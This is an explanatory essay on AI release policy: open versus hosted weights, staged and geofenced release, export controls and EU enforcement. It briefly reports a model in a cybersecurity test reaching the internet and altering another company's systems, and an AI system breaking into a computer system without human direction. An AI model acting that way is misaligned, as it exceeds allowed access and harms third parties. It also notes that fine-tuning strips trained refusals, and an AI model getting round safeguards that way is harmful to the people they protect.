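# Whether AI model releases should differ by country, time and use

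## What is released, and the three ways a release can vary

The release of an AI model consists of a developer's decisions about who may use it, from what date, and under what restrictions. For example, on June 9, 2026, the US company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that hand requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted. Three days after the launch, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic suspended all access before later restoring it.

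So one trained model had different terms for the public and for selected defenders, and the government then added a condition about nationality. Whether release terms should vary like this depends a good deal on what a developer can still control once other people have the model.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that over 100 experts helped prepare. The resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

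Many developers keep a model's weights private and sell hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests over the internet through a chat application or an API, an interface for other software. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. People often call such models open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these developers keep back the training data or the full code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that licences may also limit commercial use, restrict volume or ban using a model to train a competing one.

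Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others, such as filters that check requests and answers and monitoring of accounts, run on the provider's servers. Somebody who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, for instance to make it better at writing medical notes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and even ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened it.

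Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to obtain a model's abilities. It requires many outputs but not the weights, so even a model that never leaves its provider's servers can be distilled. Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards to also catch suspected distillation, reasoning that a copycat model could spread similar abilities without similar protections.

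### What the developer can still do at each step

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, code and data. Four levels are enough for the question of control.

A developer can keep a model for internal use. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. The developer can then observe all use, and change or stop it at will. Outsiders get no benefit from the model and cannot test it for faults.

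Under vetted access, as with Mythos 5, the developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These users normally reach the model over the internet, so the developer can monitor traffic, adjust the safeguards, close an account or shut the model down. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

When a developer opens hosted access to everyone, it keeps its powers over each account and has many more accounts to apply them to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host can authenticate users, monitor them, limit how many requests they send, and block them at any time. A host can also fix a fault for every user at once.

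This control has gaps. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model on the host's own servers, and Solaiman and colleagues note that this can override the safeguards even though the weights stay on those servers. Tse and colleagues add that a host sees little of what people do with the model's answers. The host also cannot take an answer back. Monitoring has a drawback for honest users too, because they have to trust the host with any confidential data they send.

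*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy.

Some of these powers remain. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes over monitoring and safeguarding, as Cooley tells its clients, and a company that rents the same model from a hosting firm again has a host that can oversee its use. But the user now decides whether there is any oversight, and a malicious user will choose to have none.

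| Step | Who can use the model | Monitor | Update | Block a user | Withdraw the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access | Users the developer has checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access for all | Anyone eligible for an account | Yes, but not what happens to the answers | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though the person may try again under another name | Yes |
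| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | No | Only for those who choose to install the new version | No | No, except from download sites |

The first three rows are nearly the same. Almost all the loss of control happens when the weights leave the provider's servers.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, mentions the intermediate option of giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. This case is awkward because the developer chooses the recipients but then relies on them not to share the weights.

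### Publishing weights is permanent

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any later date, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misusers. A determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral made deletion harder still for its model Mixtral 8x7B by publishing it over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. NTIA sees somewhat more scope for legal takedowns of very large models, because the people who run them are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

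Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. The difficulty of fine-tuning a large model doesn't offer lasting protection either, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered version for others to use. Most important for release rules, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight release offers "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others".

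This asymmetry is a reason to host a model first when its developer is unsure about it, since the developer can still publish the weights later. But publishing is not necessarily a mistake, because permanence is much of what attracts people who download weights. Solaiman and colleagues count stable access among the benefits of running a model locally, since the same version keeps working and depends on no outside party. Customers of Fable 5 lacked that assurance in June 2026.

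### Uniform rules and differentiated release

Under a uniform rule, the terms of release depend only on the model. Such a rule can be as strict as keeping a model secret from everyone or as permissive as publishing its weights. It can also set different terms for different models, as when Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive licences and the larger ones stricter terms.

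Differentiated release makes the terms depend on something besides the model. That can be the place, the time, or the user and the use.

Anthropic's list of supported countries is an example of variation by place. When the company released Fable 5.1, the technology site tbreak checked the list and found that it included the United Arab Emirates, for both the Claude application and commercial API access. People in unlisted countries cannot get the same service on the same terms. Limits based on location, nationality or corporate ownership are called geofencing. A provider can enforce them by blocking internet addresses from a region, or simply write them into its terms of use.

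A release can vary by time. The Chinese developer Z.ai judged its model GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company gave access first to vetted partners, then more broadly and through the API, and released the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release means widening access in steps, with time between them to find and fix problems. Delayed weight release means offering hosted access first and the weights afterwards.

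Mythos is the example of a release that varies by user and use, and the arrangement has continued beyond the original pair of models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Actual policies mix these kinds of variation. Z.ai's two-week wait varied the terms by date and by user, since the partners did not have to wait. The June order applied according to nationality, a personal attribute used as a proxy for country.

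Releasing a model on the same terms everywhere does not give every country equal access. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it and whether it is useful to them. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download. Running that model takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, even with its numbers stored at reduced precision, and Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips alone at about $200,000. Few universities in poor countries can afford that. Smaller models narrow the gap, and DeepSeek's smallest distilled ones run on a personal computer, but access remains very unequal between countries.

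The risks also differ. In Tse and colleagues' framework, whether a model is acceptable depends on how well the society receiving it can absorb the harm at the time of release. A country with good network security can tolerate a stronger hacking tool than a country without it, and a country that has had six months to repair its software can tolerate more than it could before. Taken alone, this is an argument for varying the terms of release, but an open-weight release reaches every society on the same day, including the least prepared.

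### What differentiation needs in order to work

Differentiated release does good only if the groups can be separated, the separation lasts long enough to matter, and the gain exceeds the harm to the people it excludes. The later sections set out the cases for one rule and for each kind of variation, then test them against the evidence on each of these conditions.

Separability means that people with access cannot easily pass it on to people without. A shop that charges less in one town than in another also depends on this, because the price difference fails if buyers in the cheaper town resell to people in the other. Hosted access allows some separation, depending on how well the provider can identify its users. Published weights allow no separation between countries or between users. Separation by date is easier, because nobody can download a file before the developer publishes it unless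 it leaks or partners with early access share it.

How long the separation must last depends on what people do with the time. Two weeks may be enough to repair a known set of software flaws but far too short to prepare hospitals for a new biological threat. The separation is usually useful only for the lead time, the interval between a restricted model's appearance and that of a freely available model of similar ability. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, restricting the first one protects very little.

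Restricting a release harms people who would have used the model well. Solaiman and colleagues warn that regional blocking can keep whole populations from benefiting and leave them behind in technological skill. Even within one country, some harmless requests trigger cautious safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this happened with Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

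The three conditions interact, and a rough sum makes it easier to see how:

net gain = (s × h − c) × T + D − F

Here h is the harm per month that misusers would do with the model beyond what they can already do with other tools, and s is the share of that harm the restriction prevents. c is the monthly loss to honest users, and T is the number of months the restriction holds. D is the lasting value of any defences that people build in that time, and F is the cost of setting up the checks.

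If a boundary is easy to evade, misusers will get round it while honest users obey it, so s is small and c is not. The bracket is then negative, and a longer restriction does more harm unless the defences built in the meantime offset it. A short restriction can still be worthwhile if D is large. If nobody uses the time to build defences, D is zero, and any benefit depends entirely on how well the boundary keeps misusers out.

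The hardest term to estimate is h. Tse and colleagues complain that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have, and without that comparison no one can tell how much harm a restriction could prevent.

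## The case for one rule everywhere

Two opposed camps in AI policy both favor release rules that ignore where the user lives. One wants developers to be free to publish model weights, while the other wants no model released anywhere until it passes a safety test. They disagree about how strict the rule should be, but they share many of their reasons for wanting a single rule.

### Open to all

The technology industry's main statement for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. The programmer Simon Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open-weight models in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's copy of the first version has 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Willison counted 235 by August 2, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

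The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The signatories admit "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside teams will find faults that one company would miss. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

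These arguments all concern American leadership, and the signatories do not discuss whether foreigners should have the same access as Americans. Their rule is the same for every country only because published weights are available everywhere.

*America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, an essay in the American law and policy journal Just Security, argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a leading model from scratch. They will instead adapt an open model to their own language and laws, and if American developers stop publishing theirs, they will use a Chinese one. Chinese models already accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The essay concedes that downloads do not amount to products or revenue. It also accepts that export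 controls can gain time, but denies that they can still determine who leads in AI.

Some of the support for openness is commercial. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. The case is also made outside the United States. In the week of the letter, Fortune (2026) observed that China's president, Xi Jinping, was using much the same language about openness and against restriction.

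### No release before a test

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to regulate leading models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He published the essay on June 10, 2026, two days before the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

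Amodei wants this uniformity only for the release of finished models. In the same essay, he urges democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The financial condition fits awkwardly with a rule about models, because a small company could release an equally dangerous model without the required testing. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei defends such exemptions as protection for smaller competitors. The framework suggests that a threshold based on ability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

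The proposal covers open-weight models too. In a reply to the industry letter on July 27, Anthropic published Amodei's statement that the company had never advocated banning them and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to be tested.

US policy took the opposite approach in August. The government's new voluntary review of advanced models left out open-weight ones, although officials told the industry they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

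MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues against excluding open-weight models from review in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to excuse the new version from the tests the old one needed, because publishing the weights is a business choice and the model may misbehave either way.

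A company can support mandatory testing and still oppose a ban on open weights, because a test that most open-weight models pass does not ban them. OpenAI signed the industry letter opposing such a ban and then, in September, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on a model's abilities, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

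The more serious disagreement is over the burden of proof. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release. Since nobody can recall published weights, waiting for a demonstrated harm is riskier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. But if testing comes first, an evaluator may hold back a useful model over a danger that would never have materialised.

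### Harm that crosses borders

Both camps can point out that the worst harms cross borders. A criminal can download a model in one country and attack a hospital's network in another, and an engineered virus would spread far from the laboratory that made it. A strict national rule gives little protection if developers elsewhere publish an equally capable model.

A simple formula makes the point clearer. Let r be the danger of the most dangerous model that each country allows its developers to publish, and let v be how vulnerable a particular country is to misuse of such models. Then, roughly:

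harm in country j = vⱼ × max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Every country is exposed to whatever models the most permissive country allows to be released. Amodei concludes in the July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement. Supporters of openness conclude instead that if someone is going to publish a model anyway, a national restriction mainly deprives the people who obey it.

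The best objection to a single rule is that the other term, v, varies by country. Countries differ in how well they can absorb harm, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a rule strict enough for a poorly defended country will deny a well-defended one a useful tool. Laws differ too, so the same answer from a model may be legal in one country and a crime in another.

The reply is that countries cannot each set their own bar for downloadable weights, because the most permissive country's bar applies everywhere. A cautious country can try to persuade permissive ones to become stricter, or it can reduce its own vulnerability. The second half of Anthropic's framework takes the latter approach, recommending faster software repairs, stockpiles of respirators, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, all of which help wherever a threat comes from.

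I think of this reply as strong for catastrophic harms and weak for local ones.

Defamation and unlawful medical advice mostly do harm within one country, so an international standard for releases would not help much with them. Supporters of a single release rule can leave these harms to national laws on how people use models. The argument also assumes that the weights are public. If a model is only hosted, countries could have different values of r, provided the host can tell which country each user is in.

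### Whether the danger is in the model

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, argues that how a model is released should depend on its risk. Export controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access. Foreign adversaries could still steal the weights or get them through intermediaries, and the controls would do nothing to prevent domestic misuse.

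The essay recommends that developers, under independent oversight, assess each model against what is already available. Most models would stay open to everyone, while one that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers.

However, the same ability often serves both attack and defence. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software is the same task whether the aim is to repair the flaw or exploit it. A test can measure how well a model finds flaws, but whether its release does more good than harm depends on who uses it. The essay in Just Security partly concedes this, noting that China's government may already have powerful closed models while smaller groups rely more on open ones. The same release can therefore add a lot to some adversaries' abilities and almost nothing to others'. Choosing vetted researchers also requires considering who receives the model.

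Supporters of openness reply that defenders gain more from wide access than attackers do. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. Free models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect fraudulent emails and review security logs on that scale. Stout wants governments to focus on the companies that provide hosted access, because they can see suspicious accounts and request patterns.

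Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

Both could be right about their own examples. A software repair can reach millions of machines in days, faster than a vaccine can reach millions of people. This difference is a reason to judge each kind of risk separately, as Amodei's proposal does, rather than assume that openness always helps one side. But a laboratory test can show only whether a model writes a working attack and a working repair, not how quickly hospitals will install the repair.

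A further problem with testing open-weight models is that an evaluator might approve one that refuses dangerous requests, and a malicious user could then remove the refusals. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is a poor reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but the test result still wouldn't apply to the altered model. A better solution is to test an open-weight model with its refusals already removed, because that is the version a malicious user would run.

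### Predictability and political favours

When release terms vary by recipient, whoever chooses the recipients may favor friends. The voluntary US review shows why people worry about this. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government does not plan to publish its framework, and that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds, which models are covered, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. A company that is not a trusted partner therefore cannot check whether officials treated it fairly.

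A rule that depends only on the model gives officials fewer chances to grant favours. As further protection, Anthropic's framework suggests holding models of equal ability to the same standards and letting developers challenge the agency's decisions through fast judicial review. Another option is to let the agency act only by going to court.

However, much of the benefit comes from publishing the rule, not from making it uniform. A public list of eligible countries is also predictable, and a uniform test can still leave officials plenty of discretion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before the US Congress in December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR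 Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, calls this kind of agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicts long queues for approval and rules that only the largest companies can easily meet. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that a city shouldn't do without such rules just because large chains find them easier to follow.

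Sacks also expects China not to adopt the same constraints. This raises the biggest practical problem for the test-first camp, which is that no body exists that could set a global rule. The bills are American, and so are the six developers that have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the voluntary review was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

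MacCarthy would start with narrow, technical agreements between the United States and China, which already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres. The United States could gain leverage by requiring all models, foreign and domestic, to pass its safety tests before entering the American market. Amodei would begin with compatible standards among democracies and gradually admit other countries, and thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too. These are plausible routes to a common rule, but they leave a gap until one is in place. Market access also gives the United States less leverage over a developer that gives its weights away than over one that needs American customers.

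A global test works only if every capable developer submits to it, whereas a single developer can publish a model to the whole world without anyone's agreement. If governments fail to agree on a test, the open-to-all rule applies by default to every model that some developer is willing to publish.

### One standard, different outcomes

A uniform standard means that every model faces the same published test. It does not guarantee a uniform outcome, in which every user gets the same access. Everyone takes the same driving test, for example, but only some people get a licence.

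Anthropic's framework would apply the same standard to every release. Evaluators would judge the risk of a model "as deployed", taking its active safeguards into account, so the same weights could pass in one form of release and fail in another. A release is acceptable if R(m, d) ≤ t, where R is the remaining risk of model m under deployment d, and t is a limit that is the same for everyone. The table applies this to two hypothetical models.

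| Proposed release | What the evaluator has to judge | Model with modest abilities | Model that can break into well-defended networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | The model's abilities with its refusals removed | Pass | Fail |
| Hosted access for all | What users can obtain despite filters and monitoring | Pass | Pass if the safeguards hold |
| Vetted access with some safeguards lifted | What approved users might do or pass on | Pass | Pass if the vetting is good |

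The public would get the second model with safeguards, and approved defenders would get it with fewer, much as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is differentiated release, although it comes from a single test. It also answers part of the objection about attack and defence, because the test now depends on who will use the model. In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to help developers build the vetting and user checks needed to give cyber tools to many defenders.

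A uniform standard is meaningless if its test can include any criterion. A ban on access for citizens of certain countries would qualify, since officials could publish it and apply it consistently. To exclude such rules, the test has to be limited to facts that bear on the risk. The June order would do badly by that measure, since it treated a foreign security researcher and a foreign criminal alike.

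Anthropic's framework includes a limit of this kind for developers. The agency may not favour or penalise them on grounds unrelated to their models' abilities and test results. The framework has no equivalent protection for users, so a developer could pass the test and still refuse to serve a whole country.

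## The case for different releases in different countries

American developers already refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's own limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". A developer may want to keep a capability from a rival state, to obey the law where its users live, or to account for how badly a model could harm a particular country, and people often confuse these reasons.

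These reasons depend on different facts. If China's government already had an equally good model, withholding an American one would achieve little, but an American company serving Chinese customers would still have to obey Chinese law. A friendly, well-governed country can also be very easy to hack.

### Keeping a capability from a rival state

A government denies a rival access to a model to preserve its relative strength, so the model need not be dangerous in the usual sense. Software that sorts radio signals is harmless in most hands, but if it helps a rival's army, a government trying to stay ahead of that army will count that as a loss.

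The US government made this case in 2024, in NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*. Rival states could use American weights for work on target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. They could spend the money they saved on training elsewhere, and study the design to improve their own models. Published weights also weaken US controls on exports of advanced chips. Those controls aim to slow a rival's training, and a rival that downloads a finished model can skip the training. (It still needs chips to run the model, so the controls keep some of their effect.)

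Developers have more control over the use of hosted models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this to hackers running downloaded weights. The example also shows that hackers working for hostile states can get accounts.

In June 2026, OpenAI listed nearly 190 countries and territories where it supported access to its API. The list omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. The company may block anyone who uses the API from an unlisted place or offers access there, and under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* it also blocks customers who pay from one. OpenAI gives no reasons for the list, but the omissions look much more like a list of American adversaries than a general attempt to exclude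 repressive governments or fragile infrastructure, since Afghanistan, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen are all supported.

Anthropic's September 2025 rule restricts access to Claude by ownership as well as location. Companies from unsupported regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, so Anthropic barred any organisation controlled from such a region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore office therefore loses access if a Beijing company owns it, but not if a Japanese company does. The rule's general wording could also cover a smaller stake that carries control. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

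Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such companies could also use distillation to catch up. The argument about legal compulsion is stronger than an accusation against particular customers, because even an honest firm may be unable to refuse its government. It also makes the rule very broad, so a Chinese-owned bank that wants a customer-service chatbot loses access along with a weapons contractor. The rule doesn't affect a Chinese citizen who works for a French company, whereas the June order was based on nationality.

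NTIA concedes that nobody knows how much American open models add to rival states' military research beyond what those states could do with their own models. Its 2024 analysis also assumed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. By 2026, Chinese developers such as Z.ai were publishing strong models of their own, so a ban on American weights would cost rival states less money and delay them less than NTIA expected.

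A ban that is too broad can also backfire. NTIA names South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that support open models, and suggests that developing countries may use fewer models from rival states if they have access to American ones. Denying access therefore makes most sense for a short list of states and for models that stay on the provider's servers.

### Obeying local law

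A democracy is entitled to decide what companies may do with its citizens' data, and a foreign AI developer has no better claim to an exemption than a foreign carmaker. The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes this position. When the EU was seeking access to American models, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A developer can agree with this and still withhold its model, because staying out of a market is one way to comply with its laws.

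Aithos tested 12 leading models in simulated workplaces and customer-service jobs where finishing a task could mean breaking EU law. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* reports that, in over 3,000 tests, the models complied between 7% and 54% of the time. The scenarios were designed to create conflicts, so the figures don't measure how often a model breaks the law in ordinary use. But they do suggest that a developer cannot assume that a model built for the world market will follow European rules.

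The terms for Llama 4, Meta's family of open-weight models, contain the clearest written example of a country limit. The main licence grants rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, but Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds those rights for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The two main Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion applies to both.

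The exclusion depends on where a person's permanent home is, not on citizenship, so it covers an American settled in Paris but not a French citizen settled in Montreal. It doesn't cover Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, although the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies there too. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, users in those two countries get their licence from Meta's Irish subsidiary. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* settles some less obvious cases.

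| Who | May they work with the Llama 4 weights? |
| --- | --- |
| A person domiciled in the EU, for private purposes | No |
| A company with its principal place of business in the EU | No |
| An EU resident working for a non-EU company | Yes, within the job |
| A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, but EU affiliates may not take part in development or distribution |
| A non-EU company selling a Llama-based product in the EU | Yes |
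| A customer in the EU using that product | No, but they may use the product |

Llama 4's licence bars a start-up in Berlin from building on the model, but lets an American competitor do so with engineers in its own Berlin office and sell the result to Germans. The exclusion therefore does not protect Europeans from the model's answers. It reduces Meta's legal exposure, and European developers bear most of the burden.

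In July 2024, before it released Llama 4, Meta blamed the policy on "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). Its complaint was about the GDPR, not the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Meta had told users that it would train on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, and a month later it received an order to pause training on EU data. It still planned to launch in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical law, because it saw less uncertainty there. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators took much longer to interpret existing law than regulators elsewhere.

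*Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* reports that Meta had also withdrawn generative models from Brazil after the data protection authority there struck down part of the company's privacy policy.

### How often Europe has to wait

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on how common such decisions are. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

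The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text models. The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the gap between them to tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. So part of what companies call strict law is uncertainty about how regulators will apply it.

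These attributions rely on public sources, and companies often have an interest in blaming regulators. Apple's dispute with the Commission shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not launch on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a later launch. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to rivals. Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the law would give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the power to send messages and make purchases. Apple had proposed an intermediary to make such access safe, and planned to roll it out over 18 months after launching Siri AI, but the Commission refused.

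The Commission replied that the decision to withhold the assistant was "Apple's and Apple's only". The blogger Tsai (2026), who quotes the reply, thinks the intermediary did not yet exist and that Apple was asking for a period of exclusivity in return for a promise. Europeans would get the same assistant on Macs, so the delay has little to do with whether the underlying model is safe for them.

Neither case involved the AI Act, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. But GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

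Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to limit a model's release. According to its *Article 93* page, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes market restriction as a measure for serious cases. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, which the same article puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers cover every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

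The Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. Its guidance describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a European association of small technology firms criticises Europe's "silence" after an AI system broke into a computer system without human direction.

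A withdrawal order would work well against a hosted model but not against weights that people have already downloaded. NTIA foresaw that a determined government would then have to block the foreign websites that host the files.

### Fitting the release to local risks

The same model can do more damage in one country than in another, as Tse and colleagues recognise in their framework. A developer that took this seriously would look at a country's hospitals, power grid, languages and election calendar before choosing the terms of release there.

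The difficulty is that the people who misuse a model may not live where the harm occurs. For a hosted model, a rough formula separates the two:

harm in country j = vⱼ × (aⱼⱼ + fⱼ)

Here vⱼ is again the country's vulnerability, aⱼⱼ is the misuse that people inside the country direct at it, and fⱼ is the misuse that comes from abroad. Closing access in country j can reduce only aⱼⱼ. Suppose a tenth of the attacks on a country's hospitals come from inside it. Blocking a hacking tool there would prevent at most that tenth, and it would stop all the hospitals from using the tool to find their own security flaws.

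Weak defences against cyberattacks are usually a reason to give a country's defenders access to a model sooner. Limits on a model's release in a particular country make more sense when the user and the victim are the same person or live near each other, as with wrong medical advice.

Language is a plausible case of this kind. Models learn from examples to refuse harmful requests, and a model that has seen few examples in a language may understand a dangerous question but not refuse it. Meta supports 12 languages for text in Llama 4, and warned that Llama 2 and Llama 3, which it trained mainly on English, would perform less well in other languages. ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, a summary of Meta's documentation, adds that developers who use the models in unsupported languages are responsible for the risks. However, a list of supported languages does not show how often safeguards fail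 in the others. To justify a stricter release in a particular country, a developer would need to test the model with the same harmful requests in that country's language and in a supported one, and compare the results.

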